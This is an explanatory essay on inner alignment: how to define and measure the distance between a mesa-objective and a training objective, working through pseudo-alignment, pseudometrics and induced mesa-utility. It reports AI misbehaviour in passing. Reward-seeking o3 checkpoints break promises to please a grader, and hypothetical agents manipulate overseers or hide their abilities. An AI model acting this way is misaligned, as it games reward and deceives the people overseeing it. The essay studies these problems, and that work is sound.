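# Measuring the distance between a learned system's objective and its training objective

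## What are the two objectives, and why measure the gap between them?

Developers train a machine learning system by choosing a numerical score, called the training objective, and running a procedure that adjusts the system's parameters until it scores well on a set of training tasks. The score might be the number of games won, or how accurately the system predicts the next word of a text. The usual procedure, gradient descent, changes the parameters in many small steps, each in a direction that improves the score. Nobody programs the system's behaviour line by line or specifies how it works internally.

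Such a system may also select among options itself. A chess program that looks ahead considers many possible moves, scores the positions they lead to, and plays the move with the best score. If a system learns this kind of search through training instead of being programmed to do it, the score it uses to select its outputs can differ from the score that training used to select the system. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, ask how far apart the two scores are and how to measure the difference.

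### Optimizers inside and out

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplied most of the terms. It defines an optimizer by its internal process, not by whether its behaviour is useful. A system is an optimizer if it searches through a space of possibilities (outputs, plans, strategies) for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no search; its designer did the searching. An image classifier is generally not an optimizer either, although an optimizer produced it.

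The training procedure does meet the definition, since it searches through possible parameter settings. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer, and the criterion it uses to select among whole systems is the base objective (f). When the selected system is also an optimizer, they call it a mesa-optimizer (m), from a Greek word for "below", as the counterpart of "meta". The criterion the mesa-optimizer uses in its own search is the mesa-objective (g). Developers specify f but not g, which is whatever objective training leaves in the parameters. The mesa-optimizer is the whole trained network, which runs a search as part of its computation, not a smaller agent inside it.

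Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to explain why training might produce a search. Suppose that a system may face N kinds of task, each needing different behaviour, and that training can apply a fixed amount P of optimization. Ready-made responses have to cover all N kinds, so each kind gets only a share of P. A search that runs when a task arrives applies all of its optimization, x, to that task. If installing the search uses c(x) of P, each task receives (P − c(x))/N + x in total. As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and nearly all the optimization comes from the search, so varied tasks should favour systems that search.

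In 2019 this was conjecture, and the paper predicted that mesa-optimizers would appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) now provides a small example. It analyzes a network that learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by trial and error, with no planning algorithm built in. Some of the network's internal channels record which way a box will move from each square. The network extends these paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and when a path runs into an obstacle, it prunes the last few steps so that another can emerge. Wiping the stored contents of the 59 channels that carry the plan cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. So training can produce a network that plans. It is less clear whether this network is an optimizer in the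 strict 2019 sense, because it chooses between rival paths by strength of activation, which may or may not amount to an explicitly represented objective.

### Agreement in training and agreement elsewhere

Hubinger and colleagues call closing the gap between f and g the inner alignment problem, and a system whose g departs from f is inner misaligned. Outer alignment is the match between f and what the developers intend. The distance between f and g doesn't measure outer alignment, so a system could agree with f perfectly and still do something nobody wanted because f was a poor choice.

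A mesa-optimizer is robustly aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective across different distributions of tasks. It is pseudo-aligned if the two agree on the training data but not on all the data the system may encounter later. The paper gives the example of an agent that learns to reach the doors in a set of mazes where every door happens to be red. In these mazes, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. If the doors were blue and other objects were red, an agent with the second objective would navigate just as competently, but it would go to the red objects instead of the doors. Reaching something red is a proxy goal, which means it favours the same behaviour as the true goal on the training tasks but different behaviour on others.

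Biological evolution is the other stock example. It selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans pursue food, company and comfort, and sometimes decide to have no children. Hubinger and colleagues warn that the analogy does not hold up when examined closely. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introduction to the subject, still repeats it, and explains that the two objectives can differ because they "only have to agree on the training data".

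### Why training cannot tell them apart

Suppose, for simplicity, that a mesa-optimizer always finds the best course of action by its own standard. Hubinger and colleagues then summarize the relationship in two equations:

θ* = argmax_θ E[ O_base(π_θ) ]

π_θ = argmax_π E[ O_mesa(π | θ) ]

Here θ stands for the system's parameters and π for a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation. E is an average over the situations that may arise, and "argmax" means the choice that maximizes the quantity after it. O_base and O_mesa are the paper's symbols for the base objective and the mesa-objective. In the lower line, the parameters fix a mesa-objective, and the system follows the policy π_θ that scores highest on it. In the upper line, training keeps the parameters θ* whose policy scores highest on the base objective.

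O_mesa does not appear in the upper line. The parameters affect the training score only through the policy they produce, so two settings with different mesa-objectives get the same score if they produce the same actions on every training task. The score then provides no basis for selecting the one whose mesa-objective matches f.

The simplifying assumption also leaves out the fact that real systems search imperfectly, and a system can earn good scores because of its mistakes. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimize the amount of stuff in existence. It wrongly believes that the dirt it removes ceases to exist, so it cleans well until it learns otherwise.

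A button and a lamp provide the clearest example of a tie between two objectives. In the training environment, pressing the button always turns on the lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The base objective rewards only the light. One system maximizes button presses and another maximizes lamp light, but both press the button as often as they can, so they get the same score. An observer could still tell which objective is being rewarded, because the reward arrives with the light rather than with the press. Selecting systems by their output doesn't use this information. The two systems would behave differently if someone cut the wire between the button and the lamp, or added a switch on the wall.

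A similar problem arises with large language models. A model that seeks the approval of its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) behaves identically to one that pursues the intended objective, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To distinguish the two, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained copies of a model on synthetic documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewards, then tested whether the copies' behaviour changed to match. They used models from partway through a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. A late version broke an explicit promise to finish its task 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were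 40% and 24%.

The 2019 terms fit this case only loosely. The grader supplies the training score, so a model that pursues the grader's approval may have an objective close to f but far from what its developers intend, which makes this at least partly an outer alignment failure. But the gap is hard to measure for the same reason as in the lamp example. Both objectives lead to the same outputs in all the available evidence, so they can only be told apart when the situation changes.

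*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers a system that has internalized a proxy for the utility recorded in its training data. Without an assumption about how the proxy and the recorded utility are related, the system's behaviour in old situations places no useful limit on what it will do in new ones. Limits become possible in principle if the two are statistically related to a known degree, and we would expect some relation if pursuing the proxy served the system well in training. This is a good reason to measure the gap, because knowing that g lies within a certain distance of f might let us calculate such limits, while a yes-or-no label like "misaligned" would not.

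### The scatter plot

Hubinger and colleagues had no such number, but they hoped that "better theoretical measures of alignment" might one day support provable guarantees about how closely a mesa-optimizer matches the base objective. They pointed to a graph as a starting point. The forum post *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* later described the lack of a formal connection between the two objectives as the whole point of the problem.

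The graph comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), which trained agents on nine Atari games without access to the game score. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict which of two short clips of play a judge would prefer, and its output served as the agent's reward. The researchers could then check the reward model against the game score, which was the true reward. They cut play into stretches of 25 or 1,000 steps and plotted each stretch as a point, with true reward on one axis and learned reward on the other. If the two rewards match perfectly, the points fall on a straight line.

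In the racing game Enduro, the learned reward and the game score nearly lined up. In Q*bert, a reward model trained on human judgments did not capture small differences over 25 steps, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but its reward lined up well with the score over 1,000 steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, the reward model trained on human judgments failed, partly because the human judge penalized dying and the game score does not.

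Hubinger and colleagues describe the test as one of a monotonic relationship, in which one reward goes up whenever the other does. Ibarz and colleagues ask for a linear relationship, which is stricter. The difference matters when outcomes are uncertain, because two rewards that rank single outcomes identically can still disagree about averages. Suppose three outcomes have true scores of 0, 1 and 10 and learned scores of 0, 9 and 10, and the choice is between the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the worst or the best. The gamble averages 5 on both sets of scores, so it is better than the middle outcome by the true scores, where that outcome gets 1, but worse by the learned scores, where it gets 9.

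*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) measures the distance between the two sets of totals as √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is their correlation. On a plot of the totals, the distance is 0 when the points lie on a rising straight line and 1 when they lie on a falling one. For the three outcomes above, weighted equally, ρ is about 0.65 and the distance is about 0.42.

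The scatter plot has two weaknesses as a measure of inner alignment. The reward model was a separate network that the researchers could query, but they would have no such access to a mesa-objective. The plot also covers only sampled behaviour. When Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents against them, the agents in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye found loopholes. Predicted reward rose while the true score collapsed, because optimizing the learned reward had led the agents into situations where the two rewards disagreed.

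### What a distance has to do

Mathematicians call a function a metric if it assigns a non-negative number to every pair of things in a set and obeys four rules:

- The distance from a thing to itself is zero.
- The distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A.
- Going from A to C by way of B is never shorter than going directly (the triangle inequality).
- Two different things are never at distance zero.

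A pseudometric keeps the first three rules and drops the fourth, so two different objectives can be at distance zero. Gleave and colleagues argue that this is usually the right kind of distance for objectives, because two objectives can differ and still be equivalent in practice. Doubling every score, or adding five to each, changes no choices, but a metric would have to assign a nonzero distance between the old and new scores. The triangle inequality is useful when the true objective is hard to evaluate. One can build an easier stand-in known to lie within ε of it, measure the distance to the stand-in, and be wrong by at most ε. Both definitions assume that the things compared belong to one set, but according to the forum post *An observation about Hubinger et al.’s framework for learned optimization*, base and mesa-objectives do not.

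The rules alone permit many useless distances. A useful one should ignore differences that would not change any choice, including choices the system has yet to face. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers A to B to C and a system that has learned to prefer A to C to B. While A is available, both pick A. If A becomes unavailable, the system picks C, the user's last choice. A distance based only on what the system does while A is available would be zero.

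The distance should also grow with the harm done. The standard measure of harm is regret, the amount of base score lost by choosing what the other objective prefers. Suppose the system chooses C over B. If the user's scores for A, B and C are 10, 9 and 0, this mistake loses 9 points, but if they are 10, 1 and 0, it loses only 1. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) shows that the obvious candidate, straight-line distance, tracks harm poorly. This distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between scores. It can be arbitrarily large between an objective and a positive multiple of itself, even though the two rank everything identically. It can also be arbitrarily small between an objective with tiny scores and its exact negative, which ranks everything in the opposite order.

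Finally, the distance has to be computable. On one toy control task, a candidate distance that Gleave and colleagues tested took 31 hours to compare a handful of hand-written objectives, while two others took less than two hours. Both objectives were available to evaluate in those comparisons. With a mesa-optimizer, only the training objective f is available, and the learned objective g has to be inferred from the system's behaviour or internals.

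## Can the two objectives be compared at all?

*An observation about Hubinger et al.’s framework for learned optimization*, a forum post online by August 2022, argues that the distance between the two objectives is undefined because they take different kinds of input. Mathematicians treat a function's domain, the set of inputs it accepts, as part of its definition. Two functions can agree only on inputs that both accept.

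When a program learns to play Go, training searches through a set S of possible systems, and the base objective f gives each whole system a number, such as 0.62 for a program that wins 62% of its games. In each position, the trained program searches through a set Σ of internal candidates, perhaps lines of play, and its mesa-objective g gives each candidate a number, such as 14.5. In symbols, f: S → ℝ and g: Σ → ℝ, where ℝ is the set of real numbers. Since f scores programs and g scores lines of play, no input gets a number from both, and the question of whether they agree about a position, or about a thousand positions, has no answer yet.

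The author raises this objection to several of the 2019 terms. "Gap" suggests two comparable things with some space between them. "Robustly aligned" requires g to agree with f across task distributions, and the only literal reading the author can find is an extreme one in which S and Σ are the same set. The learned system would then have to search through whole systems, as training does. Hubinger and colleagues used "internalization" for a process in which training adjusts the mesa-objective until it is robustly aligned. They described how information about f might reach the system, either through the parameter updates or through the tasks themselves, but this leaves open what it would mean for g to match f.

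Hubinger later defined inner alignment more tightly, calling a mesa-optimizer inner aligned if the best policy for its mesa-objective is "impact aligned" with the base objective. By his earlier definition, an agent is impact aligned with humanity if it does nothing that people would judge to be bad. That definition doesn't carry over to the base objective, because people can judge a single action, while the base objective only scores systems.

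### Undefined or impossible?

The author then draws a stronger conclusion, that robust alignment is impossible. Anyone who trains a mesa-optimizer must accept that it pursues an objective nobody explicitly designed. At best, we could keep revised versions of two weaker terms, proxy alignment and approximate alignment.

This doesn't follow. If "agree" has no meaning for f and g, then "f and g never agree" has no meaning either, except in the trivial sense that functions with different domains are not identical. The milder terms have the same problem, because g can't be approximately the same function as f without a common domain. The remark about undesigned objectives still holds, but it is about where g came from. An objective that nobody wrote down could still favour the same outputs as f on every task.

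The post concedes much of this. Its argument shows only that one cannot keep both its formalization and the whole 2019 framework. The formalization may be at fault, in which case people who speak of agreement between the two objectives should state the assumptions they rely on. The post also allows that someone might define a comparison for a particular class of base objectives.

The formalization leaves some things out. As written, g does not depend on the task, so, as a commenter pointed out, the search would pick the same candidate every time. The author also grants that internal candidates must correspond to outputs in some way, but sees no need to specify how. Comparing f and g requires that correspondence. A line of play leads to a move, and the program's moves determine how many games it wins, so f and g are connected even though their domains differ.

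### Two robots in one world

If objectives with different domains couldn't be compared, we would have to reject comparisons that everybody makes. Another commenter imagines two robots, one that wants to turn the world into paperclips and one that wants to turn it into staples. Each robot uses its preferences to search over its own actions, and the two sets of actions are different. By the post's reasoning, we couldn't call the robots misaligned with each other, even though they are plainly pushing the same world toward different outcomes. The commenter proposes giving each robot a utility function, which scores every state of the world. These functions belong to our abstract model of the robots and not to their hardware, but that is no reason to avoid them where the model holds.

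This is a good answer to the claim that the comparison is impossible. It translates a robot's score for a state of the world into a score for the action that leads to that state. The same translation works for f and g only if both are about the world, and neither has to be. For example, f could be a game score, which depends on the state of the game, but it could also be the usual score for next-word prediction, which depends only on the probabilities a model gave to the words of a text. And g might be about anything the system can represent.

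### What an objective can be about

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, an essay on how agents might model themselves and their surroundings, draws a boundary between agent and environment and names four kinds of thing a utility function can score: environment states, observations, internal states and actions. Four functions link them in a loop. "Observe" turns an environment state into an observation, "orient" turns the observation into an internal state, "decide" turns the internal state into an action, and "execute" turns the action and the current environment state into the next environment state.

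| What gets the score | Example from the essay |
|---|---|
| Environment states | A paperclip maximizer |
| Observations | A video game agent that values seeing the score |
| Internal states | "Happiness bot", which cares only about being happy |
| Actions | "Twitch-bot", which cares only about twitching |

A system's utility can also depend on its internal state and its action together, as in a question-answering system, where the answer with the highest utility depends on the question.

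In simple environments, it can be hard to tell whether an agent values environment states or its observations of them. If the agent sees everything, each state produces its own observation, and *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* notes that the agent could then be valuing either. The difference matters once something can fool the agent's camera.

An agent's behaviour can rule out some types of utility function, given an assumption. An agent that takes different actions at different times can't have a fixed utility function over actions alone, because it would then always take its favourite action. A commenter objected that an agent indifferent to everything might do anything. The reply was to assume that no two courses of events have equal utility. This assumption seems plausible for a complicated utility function over a small set of actions, but less so for a simple one over states of the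 world.

The essay also considers agents that assign utility to the linking functions themselves. Suppose an agent seeks a human overseer's approval. If it scores its actions by the approval they earn, it has a reason to manipulate the overseer, for example by persuading them that it is conscious and deserves reward. If it instead scores whole "decide" functions by the approval they earn, a function that openly manipulates people scores badly, but one that only looks safe might still score well.

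The base objective resembles this last type. It scores a system as a rule that takes tasks to outputs, much as the second approval-seeker scores a "decide" function. The mesa-objective scores candidates for one occasion. The essay shows a way across. Let decide* be the rule that gets the highest score, and define a new utility over internal states i and actions a:

U(i, a) = 1 if decide*(i) = a, and 0 otherwise.

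An agent that maximizes U one step at a time behaves exactly like an agent that set out to implement decide*. So scores for rules can be translated into scores for actions, but this translation discards almost all information except which action is best. Suppose that three actions in some situation would have added 10, 9 and 0 to the rule's score. Under U they get 1, 0 and 0, so the second action scores the same as the third despite being nearly as good as the first. A distance built on U couldn't track regret, because U doesn't record how much each mistake lowers the rule's score.

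### A table that has converged

One commenter on the observation post offers what looks like a flat counterexample. Take an environment with three states, and a table with an entry for each action in each state. A simple learning rule moves each entry towards the reward just received plus a discounted estimate of the reward still to come. Run it until the entries stop changing. In the most favourable case, and if each action always leads to the same place, every entry satisfies

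Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the state that follows, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. A system that picks the highest entry in each state earns as much discounted reward as any policy could. If no system can learn its base objective, what has this one failed to learn?

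In its own environment, the table doesn't differ from the base objective in any way that matters. The example shows that an internal score can stand in the right relation to an external one, but that relation depends on the Bellman equation. The base objective scores a whole policy, while the table scores each action in each state, and the equation links the two. Someone who knows γ and where each action leads can solve it for the reward r, but the table's entries alone don't reveal the reward.

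The table also depends on the environment. Suppose a door leads to a room where the agent can collect a reward of 10 and finish, and γ is 0.9. The entry for going through the door is then 9. If someone blocks the doorway, the entry stays at 9 until further training corrects it, even though the reward function hasn't changed. The table records what actions were worth in one environment, whereas robust alignment concerns agreement when conditions change.

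The table is probably not a mesa-optimizer in any case, because programmers wrote the step that picks the highest entry and the rule that ties the entries to reward, and training only filled in the numbers. The two systems that tied in the button and lamp example show why the commenter is wrong to suggest that any system trained to completion has learned its base objective.

### Objectives in the system's own terms

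A more sympathetic commenter attributes the mismatch to world models, the internal representations that systems use to predict what will happen. On this view, f evaluates things as people understand them or as the formal training setup describes them, while the mesa-objective evaluates things as represented in the system's own world model or, if it has none, something more local such as its actions. If both descriptions are of the same world, it should be possible to match them, and the type problem becomes a problem of interpretation.

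There is some reason to expect a capable system to contain a model of its environment that can be interpreted. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proves that any agent able to handle a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The model must be more accurate if the agent is to perform better or handle more complex goals. The paper also shows how to extract this model from the agent's policy. These results make it less likely that a capable system's internals correspond to nothing outside it. But a predictive model only covers what actions lead to, so two agents with the same model can have different objectives. Extracting the model from the policy also doesn't identify the internal quantities that g scores.

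In the mazes with red doors, the comparison depends on how we translate g's internal features. Suppose g favours plans that end with a certain feature switched on, and in the training mazes this feature comes on at the doors, all of which are red. If we translate the feature as "door", g matches f, but if we translate it as "red thing", the two differ wherever another red object appears. Every training maze fits both translations, so a careless choice could make a misaligned g count as aligned. Another commenter on the post calls reference, the question of what an internal symbol stands for, a core issue in alignment that still lacks solid foundations.

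### Is reward an objective?

One could also reply that the post doesn't go far enough, because a reward function is not an objective of any type. Alex Turner argues this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), which concerns policy-gradient methods. In these methods, the system tries actions and receives rewards, which set the direction and size of its updates. The updates make well-rewarded actions more likely by strengthening the computations behind them. A utility function represents how good outcomes are relative to one another, but in Turner's account reward shapes the network's habits of thought, and the finished system need not pursue it. He would call an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably made choices such as getting the reward without eating the pizza over eating the pizza without getting the reward.

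If Turner is right, measuring the distance from g to the reward function means comparing a motive with a training tool. *Two notions of a goal* makes the point more gently by separating target states, which an agent acts to bring about, from success metrics, which shape its dispositions through feedback. Both processes happen at once in people, who never stop learning, but a system whose training has ended only pursues target states.

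None of this prevents a comparison. Turner's point is about causes, and a comparison only needs two functions. The average total reward that a policy would earn is a definite number whether or not anything pursues it, and the basic policy-gradient update moves, on average, in the direction that increases this number fastest. So we can compare systems against f even if no system has it as a goal. Whether trained systems come to seek reward is a separate empirical question, of the kind Højmark and colleagues' o3 experiments address.

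Turner's view does show that "objective" is used loosely. The reward function scores single steps and f scores whole systems, so getting from the reward function to g takes one more translation. There is also a practical difficulty, because training shapes the system through a finite list of rewards for things that happened in training. A game's scoring code can evaluate a position that no player has ever reached, but a set of human ratings covers only what the raters saw. To compare g with f on new tasks, someone has to decide what the standard behind f implies there, because the training record doesn't determine it.

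### A distance relative to a translation

The type argument therefore establishes less than its author first concluded, but it does show that f and g have no distance between them as they stand. Defining a distance requires a set of things that both objectives can score and a way of translating each objective to that set. Different choices of these can give different distances for the same system.

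Suppose that the base objective rewards the lamp being lit, and that the system wants its camera to show a lit lamp. Give each action a score for what it brings about:

| Action | Result | Score by f's standard | Score by g's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button | The lamp is lit and the camera shows it | 1 | 1 |
| Do nothing | The lamp is dark and the camera shows it | 0 | 0 |
| Tape a photo of a lit lamp over the lens | The lamp is dark but the camera shows a lit lamp | 0 | 1 |

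If the common set contains only the first two actions, which were the only ones available in training, the objectives are identical and the distance between them is zero under any pseudometric. If the set also includes the tape, they differ on one of the three actions. Both results are correct, so a claim that g lies within ε of f is incomplete unless it specifies the set of things scored and the method of translation.

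Interpreting an internal feature as "door" requires a theory of what the feature means. Linking internal candidates to outputs takes less guesswork, because that link is part of how the system works. A commenter on the post argues that some such link must exist, since the system produces outputs, and therefore proposes rewriting both objectives as scores for outputs on each task. Another commenter would swap a different goal into the system's search and check whether the system's score on f improves. Both proposals rely on outputs because training scores the system on them, and because a mesa-optimizer's search, even happiness bot's, ends in an output whatever its objective is about.

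## How are both objectives rewritten as scores for outputs?

The commenter on *An observation about Hubinger et al.'s framework for learned optimization* who proposes scoring outputs derives one set of scores from f and another from g.

For example, a simulated mouse in a room can go to the corner (C), the middle (M), the door (D) or the tunnel (T). These four outputs form the output space O. Each arrangement of the room is a task x in the task space X. The cheese is in the corner in Task 1 and in the middle in Task 2. The base objective rewards getting cheese, but the mouse has learned to seek the corner.

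### From plans to places

The mouse chooses where to go by searching over plans, which form its internal search space Σ. Suppose it considers four plans. Its mesa-objective g gives a plan 1 point for ending in the corner and subtracts half a point for each lap of the room on the way.

| Plan | Where it ends | Score under g |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the corner | C | 1 |
| Run six laps, then go to the corner | C | −2 |
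| Go straight to the middle | M | 0 |
| Go straight to the door | D | 0 |

The output map φ turns each plan into the place where it ends. The system's output on task x is then

m(x) = φ(argmax_σ g_x(σ))

where σ is a candidate in Σ. The system finds the candidate with the highest score, and φ turns it into an output. The subscript on g_x lets the scores depend on the task, which the original post's formalization did not allow. For this mouse they happen to be the same in both tasks, because the corner never moves.

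The next step transfers the scores from plans to places. The preimage of an output is the set of candidates that φ turns into it, so the preimage of C contains the first two plans. The commenter gives each output the score of the best candidate in its preimage:

u_m(x)(o) = max of g_x(σ) over all σ with φ(σ) = o

This is the induced mesa-utility, a score for output o on task x. It is 1 for the corner and 0 for the middle and the door. No plan leads to the tunnel, so T has an empty preimage and there is no maximum to take. The commenter would give such an output "some very small number or −∞", which ensures that it never gets the highest score but causes problems for many distance measures.

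The system gives the output with the highest u_m, unless there is a tie. Each candidate belongs to exactly one preimage, so the best candidate overall is also the best in its own preimage, and no other preimage contains a better one. If the two best candidates have equal scores but lead to different outputs, those outputs also tie on u_m, and the system's choice between them depends on something other than g.

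Averaging the scores in each preimage would not work. The two corner plans average −0.5, below the 0 for the middle and the door, so the averages would favour places the mouse does not choose. The mouse never runs six laps, because a better plan is available, and the score of a plan it would never carry out should not affect the result.

The induced mesa-utility also records how g rates the outputs that the system does not choose, which the earlier translation from rules to actions did not. Watching the mouse would show only that the corner ranks highest.

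The construction allows g to be about things other than outputs. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* describes a woman, Alice, who is willing to die to save someone she loves. We can describe her as valuing a world in which that person survives, or as giving immense utility to the act of saving them whenever she believes they are in danger. Her behaviour fits both descriptions. The induced mesa-utility is like the second, because it scores acts in given circumstances. We can therefore use it for objectives about the world, camera images or internal states, but it doesn't record which of these the objective is about. If the corner is always the darkest place in the room, a mouse that seeks the corner and a mouse that seeks darkness can have the same u_m.

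### From whole systems to places

On the other side, the commenter treats each system as a function that assigns an output to every task, and assumes that the base objective is an average over tasks:

f(m) = E_{x∼ν}[ u*(x)(m(x)) ]

The value f(m) is the average score of the system's responses to tasks x drawn from the task distribution ν. Each response is scored with a function u*, called the base utility. For the mouse, u* is the amount of cheese obtained. The tunnel comes out near the middle of the room, where the mouse can reach half of the cheese in Task 2.

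| | C | M | D | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base utility u*, Task 1 (cheese in the corner) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Base utility u*, Task 2 (cheese in the middle) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Induced mesa-utility u_m, Task 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no plan |
| Induced mesa-utility u_m, Task 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no plan |

If the two tasks are equally likely, this mouse has an f of 0.5, because it gets all the cheese in Task 1 and none in Task 2. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have an f of 1.

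The commenter expects u* to exist mainly because the usual training methods evaluate models by their outputs on tasks drawn from some distribution. In next-word prediction, for example, the task is a stretch of text, and the output is a probability for every possible next word. The base utility of that output is the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the word that actually follows. So O has to contain sets of probabilities rather than single words, and any mesa-objective would have to be translated into scores for those sets.

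### When the base objective is not an average

The commenter also suggests that u* should exist for an arbitrary f under some regularity conditions, inspired by the axioms of expected utility theory, but doesn't list them. The main one is easy to work out: the gain from changing a system's output on one task must not depend on its outputs on other tasks. With two tasks, write f(a, b) for the score of a system that gives a on the first and b on the second. A base utility exists exactly when

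f(a, b) + f(a′, b′) = f(a, b′) + f(a′, b)

for every choice of outputs. The mouse's f passes, for instance with the corner and the middle. Always going to the corner scores 0.5 and always going to the middle scores 0.5, which add up to 1. Following the cheese scores 1 and going to the wrong one of the two places each time scores 0, which also add up to 1.

Suppose the developers want varied behaviour and add a bonus of 0.2 for going to different places in the two tasks. The first pair still adds up to 1, but the second now adds up to 1.4, so no base utility can reproduce this f. Nor can a base utility reproduce a criterion that counts only a system's worst task, because the first pair would add up to 0 and the second to 1.

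One fix is to treat the two tasks as one larger task whose output is a pair of places. Any f that depends only on the outputs then has a base utility, because f can score the pair. But the mouse's g scores plans for one task at a time, so someone would have to decide how to combine its scores for the two tasks.

Sometimes rescaling the objective is enough. The probability that a language model gives to a whole training text is the product of the probabilities it gives to successive words, not an average. The logarithm of that probability is a sum, and it ranks models in the same order as the probability does. If only the ranking of systems matters, we can use the logarithm as f.

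Penalties on a system's internals cause a different problem. Hubinger and colleagues discuss training procedures that penalize the network's parameters or the time it takes to run. Two networks with identical outputs can then have different scores, so f is no longer a function of outputs alone. The natural response is to leave out the penalty and derive u* from the rest of f. Another commenter on the post expects this to be manageable, since the training procedure's designers presumably understand how it evaluates systems.

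That seems right for a penalty that somebody wrote into the formula, but the penalty can still affect which system training selects. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a penalty on running time could favour a pseudo-aligned system over a robustly aligned one that would score better without the penalty, because a proxy can take less computation than the base objective. The full f would then give the higher score to the system whose objective is further from u*. A small distance from u* therefore means agreement with the part of f that concerns outputs, and training may not have selected for that part alone.

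We could avoid splitting f by treating both objectives as functions of the network's parameters, as EleutherAI's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* does. The paper is about the possibility that an agent inside a network influences training so that improving the base objective also improves the mesa-objective. Functions of the parameters can easily include penalties on parameters, but EleutherAI also considers requiring both objectives to give the same score to models that behave the same on all inputs, which would rule out such penalties.

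Measuring a distance over parameters requires the learned objective to score parameters too. This is difficult because the mouse's g scores the mouse's own plans, and it isn't obvious what score g should give a different network. The induced mesa-utility scores any system s by averaging u_m(x)(s(x)) over tasks, but this average depends on how likely each task is and on the units in which g scores each task. Comparing scores for outputs lets us examine each task before deciding how to combine the tasks.

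The formula for f also requires ν to stay the same when the system changes. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* points out that what people type into Google depends on what Google can do. It adds that an agent could have an incentive to hide its abilities so that people ask it easier questions. If a better answer to one question changes which questions people ask next, the value of that answer depends on how the system handles those questions. The condition for a base utility then fails unless we redefine a task to include the whole series of questions.

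### Less orderly searches

So far we have assumed that a plan leads to the same output on every task. The commenter notes that the map from plans to outputs could differ between tasks. For example, the plan "turn left and keep going" ends in the corner from one starting point and at the door from another. We can then write φ_x for the map on task x and find the preimages separately for each task.

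The map must vary with the task if the system searches over policies, as Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer allows. A policy σ gives the output σ(x) on task x, so φ_x(σ) = σ(x). The induced mesa-utility of an output is then the score of the best policy that gives that output on x.

The commenter who discusses swapping a different goal into the system's search also allows the step from candidate to output to be random. Suppose the floor is slippery, and a mouse heading for the corner slides to the middle one time in ten. We can then treat the plan's output as "90% corner, 10% middle" rather than a single place. Its base utility in Task 2 is 0.1, since the mouse gets the cheese one time in ten. However, O now contains infinitely many sets of probabilities, and the mouse's few plans lead to almost none of them.

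The most serious complication is that a real system may not find the candidate that scores highest. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a mesa-optimizer that could achieve its objective by a simple strategy or a complicated one, but only the simple one serves the base objective. At first the system has found only the simple strategy and behaves well, but after running for long enough it finds the complicated one and stops behaving well.

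For this system, u_m depends on what we include in Σ. If Σ contains only the strategies the system has found so far, u_m matches its present behaviour but will change when the system finds the complicated strategy. If Σ contains every strategy the system could represent, u_m already scores the complicated strategy higher, so we can see the disagreement in advance. The second choice is better for predicting trouble, but it requires knowing about strategies the system has never found.

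The formula also permits two readings of g_x(σ) when a system has mistaken beliefs, as the cleaning robot that wants less stuff in existence does. If g_x(σ) is the score the robot actually computes, u_m favours cleaning and may agree closely with u*. If it is the score the robot would compute with correct beliefs, that agreement disappears. Anyone reporting a measured distance should therefore state which reading they used.

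If a system's errors are random in a known way, we can build them into the scores. Suppose the mouse picks each plan with probability proportional to e^{g/τ}, where a larger τ means a more random choice. The score that gives the right probability for each output is

u(o) = τ ln Σ e^{g(σ)/τ}

Here Σ is the sum over the candidates in the preimage of o. As τ approaches zero, the result approaches the maximum used above. When τ is larger, the number of plans also matters. If τ is 1 and the mouse has three routes to the middle instead of one, each scoring 0, it goes to the middle about 44% of the time and to the corner about 42% of the time, even though its best plan leads to the corner.

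All of this assumes that the objective can be separated from the search that uses it. The two are clearly separate when programmers built the search, as in TreeQN, which plans with a built-in tree search and which Hubinger and colleagues use to illustrate what an optimizer inside a network might look like. They are less clearly separate in the Sokoban network, which uses the strengths of its activations both to plan and to choose between paths.

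The commenter who proposed swapping goals worries that such comparisons describe the alignment of the goal and the search together. The induced mesa-utility partly avoids this because it uses the best candidate in each preimage, however the system searches. But it still depends on which candidates exist, so a mouse with the same goal and one extra plan, for the tunnel, would have a different u_m.

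### What f leaves open

Suppose we know f for every possible system, including systems that training would never produce, and each task has its own probability. We can then ask how much of u* this determines. Take two systems, m and m′, that behave identically except on task x, where m gives o and m′ gives o′. Every other task cancels out, which leaves

f(m) − f(m′) = ν(x) [u*(x)(o) − u*(x)(o′)]

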